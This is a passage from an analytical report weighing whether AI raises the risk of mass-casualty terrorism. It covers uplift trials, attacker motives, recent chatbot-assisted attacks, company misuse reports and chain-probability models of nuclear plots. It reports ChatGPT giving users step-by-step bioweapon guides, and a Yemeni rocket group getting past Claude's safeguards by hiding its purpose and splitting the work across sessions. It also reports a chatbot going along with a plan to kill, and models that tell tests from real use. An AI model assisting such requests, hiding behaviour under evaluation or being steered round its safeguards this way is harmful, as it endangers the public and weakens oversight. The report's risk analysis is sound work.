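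Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as the one for the central tasks, but the two were calculated separately.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent.

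This is the best available estimate of practical uplift from that generation of models, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers devised the analysis after the trial, when there is more freedom to choose a method that finds an effect. The estimate also applies only to single tasks. For the three central tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio would be about 2.7 if AI made each of three necessary tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed and the gains were independent. The trial therefore provides no evidence that small gains at each step build up into a large one, though it was too small to rule this out.

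On this evidence, Brent and McKelvey's conclusion looks premature when applied to beginners. Nearly all of Hong's participants failed, despite having eight weeks, a working laboratory and newer models than Brent and McKelvey used. The trial doesn't refute the claim about motivated users, since its participants were paid by the hour and weren't acting for a cause.

### Problems with the trials

Many of these difficulties affect every study of uplift. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such studies in biology, computer security and other fields.

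Most trials compare people using AI with people using the internet without AI, but search engines now show AI answers by default, so researchers have to create an artificial internet for the comparison group. They also have to stop that group from cheating, which is harder than in a drug trial because anyone can open a chatbot. Four people in Hong's comparison group admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Comparing each new model only with the last one can also hide the total change, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem.

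Trials are also short. Amazon's participants had a day or two and Hong's had eight weeks, while Aum Shinrikyo spent years on its weapons. A longer trial would give people time to learn to use AI well. One interviewee thought a complete beginner might show little benefit at first and much more after six months' practice. But a longer trial would also give people without AI more time to succeed, so measured uplift could rise or fall.

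The amount of practice matters because many people use the models badly. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, though some rely on it too much. Most of the specialists consulted for it thought a study of the greatest possible danger should train its participants or choose people who already know the tools. A study of today's average user should do neither. Readers often confuse these two kinds of study.

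Researchers cannot ethically let participants make a real weapon, so participants work on harmless tasks that seem to need the same skills. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about how realistic such tasks are. They also pointed out that a trial covers one route to an attack, and that finding no uplift on that route is weak evidence about the others. Volunteers also have different motives from attackers. Students may give up sooner than a fanatic would, but they are more likely to be healthy, organised and comfortable asking for help.

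Laboratory trials also lag behind the models they test. When Hong and colleagues' results appeared in February 2026, the developers had already released newer models than any in the trial. GPT-5 came out during the trial and reached participants with less than three weeks left. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but repeating a laboratory trial takes new participants and another summer. Companies also sometimes change a model during a study without telling the researchers, so participants at the end use a different version from those at the start.

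Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that testing before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

The public record is incomplete as well. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of their interviewees worked for an AI company, although the researchers had approached several. Published company results often omit basic facts, such as how long participants had for the task. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing studies would make AI look more dangerous or less.

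Developers could fix some of these problems by keeping an unchanged version of a model available for the length of a study, and research groups could share standard tasks so that results are easier to compare. Neither step would remove the permanent gap between a harmless task and a weapon.

### When AI does the work

In all these trials, AI advises a person who does the work. An AI agent carries out a task itself over many steps, using tools such as software or laboratory machines. If agents could also do the practical work, a trial of beginners following advice would miss much of the risk.

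The evidence is strongest for work on a computer. Two of the eight benchmarks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* involve long design and programming problems, where models have an advantage because the tasks require no laboratory work. Specialised models can also design biological material. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used one called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. Making and testing the designs required a trained research group with a laboratory.

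AI agents have also run experiments on laboratory equipment. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which planned well-known chemical reactions and carried them out on robotic equipment. People still moved the sample plates between machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 small experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Staff prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

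These demonstrations show that an AI system can choose the next experiment, run it through suitable equipment and learn from the result, which reduces the manual skill required. But both teams worked on harmless, well-understood procedures that suit automation, in laboratories that specialists had built and maintained. An ordinary actor would still have to get access to such a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. There is plenty of evidence on finding information and planning, and some on solving problems. Most of the public evidence on beginners doing physical work with AI advice comes from Hong's trial. There is very little evidence on recovering from failure. Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems still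 struggle to recover from basic errors in longer tasks and to reason about physical space.

No public test has shown an AI system, or a beginner with AI help, equipping a laboratory from nothing, obtaining controlled materials, or taking a project through repeated physical failures without skilled people nearby. The review predicts that lone actors will gain mainly information and help with problems, and will remain limited by their expertise and the physical work. It treats organised groups as a greater concern, since they can combine the same advice with skills and equipment they already have. Nearly all the public trials have tested individuals or very small teams, so they provide almost no evidence about such groups.

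## Who would attempt such an attack, and how have attackers used AI?

Whether AI makes a mass-casualty attack more likely depends on how much it can help, how many people want to kill on that scale, and whether they would choose a weapon that takes months of difficult work.

Amodei connected these questions in "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay he published on 26 January 2026. (He had given similar warnings for years, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.) His argument has four steps:

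1. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability.
2. Few people have the ability, and they seldom have the motive. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose.
3. AI could give the ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill or discipline.
4. There may be many such people, so sooner or later one of them will carry out an attack.

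It is hard to dispute that an attack takes both motive and ability. The rest of the argument is about how people behave, and past attackers provide some evidence of that.

### Have skilled people lacked the motive?

Amodei names some exceptions himself. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor whose homemade bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1995. The FBI took nearly 17 years to catch him. His intelligence probably helped him avoid capture, but his training was in mathematics, so it did not give him a weapon that could kill thousands. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who did have relevant training, sent the anthrax letters, but whoever sent them may not have wanted many deaths.

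So few cases in several decades suggest that few people have both the skill and the motive. They don't show that skilled people are less inclined to kill than anyone else. Almost nobody in any profession attempts mass murder, so a group as small as microbiologists would produce very few cases even at the same rate as everyone else.

But Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists. Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He argues that if an attack is hard, only capable people succeed at it, so successful attackers will be capable even if most people who want to kill are not. That argument is sound for difficult attacks, but it explains less about Gambetta and Hertog's militants, many of whom never attempted anything technically difficult.

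A group can also bring motive and skill together by recruiting. Aum Shinrikyo had Seiichi Endo, a virologist who worked with bacteria for the group. Al-Qaeda had Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology who was not an experienced weapons scientist. According to the 9/11 Commission, he spent several months trying to grow anthrax in Afghanistan, but this work did not produce a weapon. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) write in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that al-Qaeda invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological research and may have developed workable chemical devices, but has yet to show that it can use such weapons seriously. Given Endo's and Sufaat's backgrounds, neither group had attracted the ideal person, which fits Amodei's claim that the best-qualified people rarely want to take part.

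His conclusion would hold even if skilled people were as likely as anyone else to want mass killing. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country want to kill on a huge scale, and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it (both figures are invented). If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If skilled people are half as likely as others to have the motive, it is about 0.05. An AI system that gave the skill to 1% of the 1,000 would produce about ten such people in either case. The size of the danger therefore depends mainly on how many people have the motive and how many of them AI can equip.

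### Can AI equip the people who want to kill?

Amodei's argument is about the "disturbed loner" of ordinary ability, but his claim about current models concerns people with more training. He believes models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, to produce a biological weapon. Someone who has finished such a degree has already shown some patience and discipline. Amodei is forecasting that better models could help the loner too, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025, in which nearly all the beginners failed, gives that forecast little support so far.

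In Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, some of the specialists who spoke to the New York Times worried particularly about people who already had training. If they are right, AI mainly increases the damage a rare skilled attacker could do. Amodei worries about this too, but it is a different danger, and the traditional reasons for expecting few such attackers would still apply.

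The best evidence that AI can give a lone person the abilities of a team comes from computer crime. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude models that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases include a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys and separate individuals seeking money. Each kept up campaigns against several victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. The AI did much of the work itself, and all the work was on computers. Biology still requires physical work, so the hacking cases show what might happen if AI could remove that barrier too.

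### Would they choose this kind of weapon?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that the people AI could help carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. It would also take months, longer than most disturbed people could keep going. He adds that killers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no change in technology explains the switch.

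Organised groups have further reasons to avoid mass killing. Many have limited goals, such as territory or a change of government, and rely on a community for money, shelter and silence. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins wrote in the 1970s that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. In August 1998 a bomb planted by the Real IRA, a group opposed to the Northern Ireland peace agreement, killed 29 people in the town of Omagh. Outrage among Irish nationalists led the group to declare a ceasefire within weeks, and such a group could hardly have survived the reaction to a plague.

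Even groups that want to kill many people tend to stay with weapons they know. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. It explains that these weapons are dependable, most terrorist groups have few elite scientists or engineers, and long experiments give intelligence agencies more chances to find them. Glazzard and colleagues similarly argue that terrorists do innovate, but usually by finding new uses for cheap, ordinary things and seldom through cutting-edge science.

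These reasons don't apply equally to all attackers. Aum wanted to hasten the apocalypse and had no local community to please. The hijackers of September 2001 spent a long time preparing to kill thousands of strangers, and Amodei cites them as an example of patience in the service of an ideology. Other attackers have grievances and choose victims in ways that don't fit any familiar ideology. Veilleux-Lepage (2026) observes that research on AI and terrorism has barely covered them. They have no supporters to lose, so they would not be restrained as the Real IRA was after Omagh, although most of them would still lack patience and skill.

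Amodei calls the reluctance of such people "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and a very rare motive needs to appear only once. His point about fashions supports this view, because if killers copy one another, a single successful biological attack might attract imitators who had never considered the method.

His argument mostly assumes that people already have a motive before they open a chatbot, but some specialists think the conversation can affect that motive. Threat-assessment professionals, who try to identify people likely to commit violence, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning. One said that getting technical information also gives users "a feeling of power". In December 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with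 a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The case shows that a chatbot can go along with a plan to kill, but not whether Chail would have acted without it. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that software can automate radicalisation, which they describe as a messy process that depends heavily on other people.

### What the incident records can show

In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Derrick Tin and colleagues (2021) searched the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database for attacks between 1970 and 2018. They found just under 400 with unconventional weapons, or about one in 500 attacks in the database. Roughly nine in ten of these were chemical, and none was nuclear. The chemical attacks killed about 900 people in total, and the biological attacks killed fewer than ten.

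These figures support the view that terrorists rarely use such weapons and usually kill few people when they do, but they are little help in explaining why. A database of attacks has no entry for a group that considered a biological weapon and gave up, or for one that never had the idea. Researchers therefore cannot use the record to distinguish people who lacked the motive from people who lacked the skill, and Amodei's argument depends on that distinction.

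The record is also too short to rule out a rare disaster. When something has not happened in n years, statisticians use a "rule of three" to estimate how common it could still be: with 95 per cent confidence, its yearly rate is below about

3 / n

As far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has killed 100 people with a biological weapon in the past 50 years. That record is compatible with a rate anywhere from practically zero to 6 per cent a year (one such attack every 17 years). The calculation assumes a constant rate, so if AI has changed what attackers can do, the years before 2023 are a poor guide to later years.

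### AI in the attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, said the threat from terrorists' use of generative AI was "purely theoretical" without more evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. He knew of only one case, Chail's, in which someone had apparently discussed planning an attack with a chatbot. GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, has since listed several confirmed cases from 2025, including a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police, and the three attacks below.

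| Attack | What the attacker asked AI for | What happened | Public evidence that AI made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car explosion, Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police | The attacker died and seven people had minor injuries | None, and he was a serving special forces soldier |
| School stabbing, Finland, May 2025 | Months of help with a manifesto and a plan | Three girls were hurt and survived | Weak: he used it heavily, but a stabbing takes little technical knowledge |
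| Bombing of a fertility clinic, Palm Springs, May 2025 | Information about explosives | The bomber died and four people were hurt | Unclear, since such information also exists elsewhere |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the Las Vegas and Finnish attacks as examples of chatbots helping with "mass casualty events", but the only person who died in either was the Las Vegas attacker. ASIS also mentions the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The family of a badly wounded child is suing OpenAI over the attacker's use of ChatGPT, but a claim in a lawsuit does not establish what the chatbot contributed.

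To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need something like a record of an attacker getting stuck, receiving a correction from a model and then succeeding, along with reason to think he would not have found the answer elsewhere. The public accounts of these attacks contain no such evidence. They establish only that people preparing to kill consulted chatbots, which is unsurprising given how many people use chatbots for all kinds of purposes.

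Broekaert and Webber (2025) keep a database of plots and attacks in which AI helped with operational planning, and *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* reports a notable rise in such cases that year. Attackers used AI to learn about subjects from secrecy to explosives, to produce pictures of the attack they planned, and to refine their tactics through conversation. This step-by-step help resembles what Amodei fears in biology, but these plots involved conventional weapons.

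Some of the rise is probably because more people in the general population now use chatbots. Police have also learned to check suspects' devices for chatbot conversations, so they now find cases they would once have missed. A better measure would be the share of all plots that involved AI, and whether those plots succeeded more often or hurt more people than the others.

Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, finds that terrorists have been relatively slow to adopt AI and have mainly used it to improve things they already did. This is compatible with Broekaert and Webber's survey, because use can rise sharply from a low level and still fall well short of what governments had been warning about for three years. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Colin Clarke criticise the habit of treating extremists as quick and skilful adopters of every new technology. DW,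 the German broadcaster, describes a shift from propaganda towards attack planning, but relies on Broekaert and Webber for the trend, so it is not independent confirmation.

Amodei notes that attackers have already used language models, "just not with biology", and gives this as a reason not to rely on their lack of interest. These cases show that violent people will ask a chatbot for help, but not that they would spend months in a laboratory following its advice, which is the part of the objection he set out to answer.

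### Dangerous questions to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. They asked after OpenAI released a more capable model in the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

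This is good evidence that the model's safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence about attackers, because people also ask such questions out of curiosity, for a novel, to test the safeguards or to frighten somebody. Hundreds of users are also a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT. But Amodei's argument requires only one determined attacker, and even one serious user among those hundreds would still be dangerous.

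The employees' judgement that a student could follow the guides also calls for caution, because clear instructions can still fail in practice, as the trials showed. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) goes further and calls the answers "workable". Neither summary describes anyone who went on to make a weapon. CybersecAsia asks whether OpenAI should have told the police about these users. Suspending an account cannot reveal which of them had bought materials or chosen a target, and an investigation is one of the few ways to find out.

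### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's September report covers people who did much more than ask questions. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The company selected them as the most notable activity it had found, so they don't represent typical misuse.

The Yemeni case comes closest to showing that AI made a practical difference. A group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but it hid its purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. The group then test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

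The group appears to have saved the labour of several programmers, which is real uplift even though the rocket failed. But its members already had hardware, a place to test it and enough expertise to direct the work. Anthropic found the same in its other weapons-development cases, where people used Claude to build software for equipment they already understood and could get. These users are closer to the organised, well-resourced groups that worry nuclear experts than to ordinary actors.

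The five biological cases involve working scientists, several of them doing state-supported research. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and their projects could serve medicine or weapons. Some of the scientists used hidden connections or resellers to reach Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dangerous virus. Safeguards had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help "primarily clerical". In another, a newer model drafted an entire research grant application in about an hour. This saved a trained scientist some time, but grant writing is not what keeps amateurs from making a weapon.

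Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude is making worse. It has an interest in saying this, but also in showing that its monitoring catches serious misuse, and outsiders cannot check either claim.

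None of the 11 weapons and biology cases involves an untrained person trying to kill large numbers of people. This is mildly reassuring, but a case where safeguards immediately blocked an amateur's requests might not be notable enough to include, and an amateur who downloaded an open-weight model would never appear in a company's records.

### Likelier attacks and worse ones

Glazzard and colleagues conclude that analysts pay too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes. The money and time governments spend on them can't go towards preventing the attacks that terrorists actually carry out. Alarm can also reinforce itself until governments act on it, and they point out that the fear of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although President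 Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch devastating ones. Since then, terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles, and broadcast some of the attacks live.

The cases of 2025 and 2026 support them on which attacks are likely. The completed attacks involved bombs, knives or guns, and the next attacker who consults a chatbot will probably choose one of those too. That doesn't mean AI adds the most to such attacks, since using a knife or a vehicle requires very little knowledge, and instructions for simple bombs were online long before chatbots. AI's larger effect may be to encourage attackers and make them feel competent, which worries threat-assessment professionals. Restricting technical information would do little to prevent this.

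Expected harm depends on the number of deaths as well as the probability of an attack, so a very unlikely pandemic could account for more of it than all stabbings and bombings combined. Amodei worries that small chances add up across millions of people and several years, though he says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible.

That is a good reason to work on preventing the worst attacks even though none has happened. But years without such an attack can't easily refute the argument, so its supporters need evidence that the probability is more than negligible. The chatbot-assisted attacks of 2025 provide very little, because the attackers chose weapons that were already available to them.

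Police forces have a limited number of investigators, so the two priorities compete. AI companies can more easily pursue both. A system that flags users who say they want to kill could identify a future school attacker as well as a would-be poisoner, whereas a filter on advanced virology would have made no difference to the attacks in Las Vegas or Finland.

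## How much does lowering one barrier change the chance of catastrophe?

An attack that has to get past several barriers fails if it is stopped at any of them. A simple way to put numbers on this is a chain model, which estimates the chance of passing each barrier and multiplies the results:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A group with an even chance of passing each of three barriers succeeds one time in eight. With ten barriers at the same odds, it succeeds about one time in a thousand.

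Mueller (2010) did this calculation in *Atomic Obsession* for his twenty hurdles to a nuclear plot. Giving the terrorists a 50 per cent chance at each hurdle, which he thought much too generous, made their overall chance of success 1 in 1,048,576. At one chance in three per hurdle, which he considered more realistic, it fell to about one in 3.5 billion. He offered these figures as an illustration and told readers who distrust such calculations to skip them.

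### A worked example

Suppose an attacker must pass twenty barriers, each with a 0.5 chance of success. Five of them consist mostly of knowledge and planning, and an AI system raises the chance of passing each of those five to 0.9. Each improvement multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.8, so all five together multiply it by about 19, raising it from about one in a million to about 1 in 55,000.

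A newspaper could correctly report either that AI had made the attack nineteen times more likely to succeed or that an attacker with AI would still fail more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A relative figure like the first doesn't show how large a risk is unless the reader also knows how large it was without AI.

Now suppose one of the other fifteen barriers is a scarce material, and the chance of getting it is 0.001. The total chance of success starts at about 1 in 520 million, and the same help from AI raises it to about 1 in 28 million. If AI made success certain at all nineteen of the other barriers, the total would still be 0.001.

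Removing a barrier multiplies the overall chance of catastrophe by 1/p, where p is the chance of passing that barrier. Removing a barrier with a p of 0.5 can at most double the overall chance, while removing one with a p of 0.001 can multiply it by 1,000. The effect of AI therefore depends mainly on whether it raises the smallest probabilities in the chain. Under the scarcity view, the smallest probability is for materials and organisation, while under the expertise view it is for skill. If the chance of having the necessary skill were 0.001 and AI raised it to 0.1, the overall chance would rise a hundredfold, even with no change in access to materials.

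Uplift trials usually measure how much AI changes the chance of success at one or two steps of an attack. For example, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Calculating the risk of an attack from that ratio would also require figures for the other steps.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact if each number is the chance of passing that barrier for groups that have already passed every earlier one. But analysts tend to picture an average group at each step, which can make the answer far too low, because the groups that get past the early barriers are not average.

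Suppose 99 groups in every 100 have a 50 per cent chance of passing each of twenty barriers, and the remaining group has a 90 per cent chance at each. The average chance of passing a barrier is then 50.4 per cent, and raising that to the twentieth power gives about a 1 in 900,000 chance of passing them all. The true chance for a group picked at random is about 1 in 820, nearly all of it due to the more capable group. Using the average therefore understates the chance by a factor of more than a thousand, even though the result is close to the true chance for 99 per cent of the groups.

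Mueller tried to choose independent barriers, but he admits that some are linked. In his example, overcoming one barrier makes another harder to overcome, because a group that picks its members for loyalty is less likely to be betrayed but also less likely to have the technical skill it needs. He argues that the links hardly matter, because even a thousandfold correction would only raise the odds from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. But the same correction would raise his more generous figure to about one in a thousand, which is much harder to ignore.

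The number of barriers also depends on how the analyst divides the tasks. Mueller says he could have made his list longer, since some entries combine several tasks. Splitting an even-odds barrier in two should not change the plot's overall chance of success, so each half should have about a 71 per cent chance of being overcome. An analyst who gives each half 50 per cent instead halves the overall estimate without any new evidence. With thirty barriers at even odds, the same plot would have about a one in a billion chance of success.

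Other writers use shorter lists. The policy analyst Michael Levi, whom Mueller cites, supposes ten barriers with an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each, which gives about an 11 per cent chance of overcoming them all. Levi thought even those odds might convince terrorists that a nuclear plot was "too much of a stretch to seriously try". Brian Jenkins supposes three barriers with a 50 per cent chance at each, or 12.5 per cent overall.

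The model also allows a group only one try at each barrier. Five independent tries, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If a group could try five times at each of the twenty barriers, its overall chance would be 53 per cent instead of one in a million. If it could try five times at ten barriers but only once at the other ten, its chance would be about 1 in 1,400.

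Mueller considers repetition, but only of the whole plot. At even odds per barrier, a hundred separate attempts would have a combined chance of success of about 1 in 10,000, and a thousand attempts about 1 in 1,000. Repeating only the step that failed, as people do in most difficult projects, is far more efficient than starting from the beginning each time.

Not every barrier allows repeated tries. A plotter can often repeat a failed experiment, but can't try again after confiding in a police informant. Repeated tries also aren't always independent, since someone who fails because they misunderstood the problem will probably fail again in the same way. An AI system that correctly explained each failure would help correct such misunderstandings, which is a reason to take Amodei's worry about months of patient assistance more seriously than a single-try model would suggest. Those explanations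 wouldn't help with barriers where one mistake ends the plot.

### Two answers to the same question

Matthew Bunn, who thinks a capable group with stolen material might be able to build a crude nuclear device, published a calculation four years before Mueller's book. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes that two groups worldwide have nuclear ambitions and at least some chance of success, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year.

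An attempt then has to pass three stages. Averaged over the different ways of getting a weapon or material, the chance of acquiring it is 20 per cent. The chance of turning it into something that works is 40 per cent, and the chance of delivering and detonating it is 70 per cent:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056

The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034

and over ten years it is

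1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29

Bunn calls this one plausible set of inputs and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called the calculation "detailed, plausible" and noted Bunn's caution that it is not definitive.

| | Mueller, at even odds | Bunn |
|---|---|---|
| Stages multiplied together | 20 | 3 |
| Chance at each stage | 50% | 20%, 40% and 70% |
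| Chance that one attempt succeeds | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 18 |
| Number of attempts | Perhaps a dozen or so at most | About 6 in ten years |
| Chance of an attack in ten years, with 6 attempts | About 1 in 175,000 | 29% |

This gap comes mostly from the two men's estimates of the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. The number of attempts explains very little of it. Bunn knew of three to six attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years, and raised the rate to allow for undetected attempts. With the lowest rate that fits the known cases, 0.2 a year, his ten-year figure falls from 29 to 11 per cent.

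A modest disagreement about each step is enough to produce this large gap between the two estimates. Mueller's twenty barriers would give Bunn's answer if the chance of passing each one averaged 87 per cent instead of 50. For Bunn's three stages to give Mueller's answer, the chance of passing each would have to average about 1 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether a well-organised group's chance of keeping all its members loyal, for example, is nearer 50 or 87 per cent.

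The two men also have different groups in mind. Bunn counts only groups already capable enough to have some chance, while Mueller's list includes much of what it takes to become such a group. Bunn's figures are therefore less likely to be distorted by averaging in groups with no real chance. But his overall estimate depends heavily on his 40 per cent for building a working device, which is a judgement about something no terrorist group is known to have done. If the chances of acquisition and construction are both half what he assumed, the ten-year risk is 8 per cent.

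Twenty years have now passed without an attack. Bunn's inputs implied about a 50 per cent chance of that, while Mueller's made it nearly certain. Somebody who found the two equally credible in 2006 should now favour Mueller by about two to one. This is weak evidence for Mueller, and it is weaker still if governments made theft harder in the meantime, as Bunn had urged.

### The same uplift in both models

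Suppose AI doubled a group's chance of getting past one technical stage. In Mueller's model, the chance that an attempt succeeds would rise from about one in a million to about one in 500,000, and it would be hard to justify spending much money to prevent that. In Bunn's model, doubling the chance of building a working device would raise the ten-year risk of an attack from 29 to 51 per cent. People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether it matters, because they started with different views of how likely nuclear terrorism is.

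The effects of defensive measures multiply too. In one of Bunn's examples, better security halves the chance that a theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to work and discourages a fifth of attempts. Together, these changes cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 per cent. If AI also doubled the chance of building a device, the risk would be about 27 per cent, slightly below the original 29. A government can therefore compensate for a barrier that AI has weakened by strengthening a different one, if that is easier.

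The more damage an attack would do, the lower its probability must be before it is safe to ignore. Bunn puts the cost of a nuclear terrorist attack at 4 trillion dollars, so even a 1 per cent chance over ten years means an expected loss of 4 billion dollars a year. Mueller accepts that a 1 per cent chance would deserve very serious attention, but he compares the risk, as he sees it, to the chance of a wheel coming off a car at speed, which drivers accept without thinking about it. The two men roughly agree on how seriously to take a given probability, but disagree about how probable an attack is.

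### More people trying

A chance per attempt is only part of a forecast. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a standard formula for the harm from catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try, the success rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the damage a successful attempt does. The paper is mainly about whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't between great powers make such harm worse, but it also considers how AI-assisted planning could affect each factor.

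| Factor | An increase in the near term | An increase as AI advances | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | Motive and organisation |
| Success rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | Human skill and secrecy |
| Severity | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Materials, construction and deployment |

These phrases come from a scale used by British intelligence analysts. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 per cent, and "likely or probable" 55 to 75 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues stress that the ratings express confidence that a factor will increase, not the size of the increase. They add that all the ratings depend on non-state actors getting access to sufficiently capable AI.

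They think attempts could rise because AI can answer questions, unlike a manual, and would not inform on the plotter, as a human mentor might. They expect larger changes from agents that carry out parts of a plan themselves, though they note that agents are worst at deployment in the physical world. They have moderate confidence in these judgements.

The first two factors are related. Bunn expects a group to try more often when it thinks it has a better chance, so AI could increase attempts by making success look more likely, even if it isn't. The average success rate can fall as a result, because the people who try only because of AI may be less able than those who would have tried anyway.

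Suppose ten skilled people attempt an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. AI then encourages a thousand beginners to try, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The expected number of successes rises sixfold, to 0.6, even though the average success rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. Anyone looking at the growing number of failed plots might wrongly conclude that the danger was receding.

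A rare success therefore matters more as the number of attempts grows. If n people each have an independent chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the worked example, AI raised the chance of success per attempt to about 1 in 55,000. The chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 2,800 with twenty attempts and 3.5 per cent with 2,000.

The overall chance depends on whether people's chances of success are independent. Suppose again that the chance of getting the scarce material is 0.001, and that every other barrier has disappeared. If each person has a separate 0.001 chance of getting it, the chance that at least one of a thousand people succeeds is 63 per cent. But if 0.001 is the chance that any obtainable supply exists at all, the thousand people will nearly always fail together, and the overall chance stays at 0.001 however many of them try.

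Fissile material is closer to the second case because everyone who wants it faces the same few well-guarded stocks, though a group with a better plan or a willing insider may still do better than others. Skill varies from person to person, and one person's failure does not stop another from succeeding, so it is closer to the first case. A large increase in attempts would therefore be more worrying for weapons limited by skill than for those limited by a shared supply.

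Mueller has another reason to doubt that greater numbers alone would help nuclear terrorists. More plotters would be easier for the police to notice and would get in one another's way, and each failure would show the authorities a weakness to fix. This probably applies to other weapons too, as long as the police hear about the failures. A beginner who fails at home and gives up may never be noticed.

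### What forecasters expect

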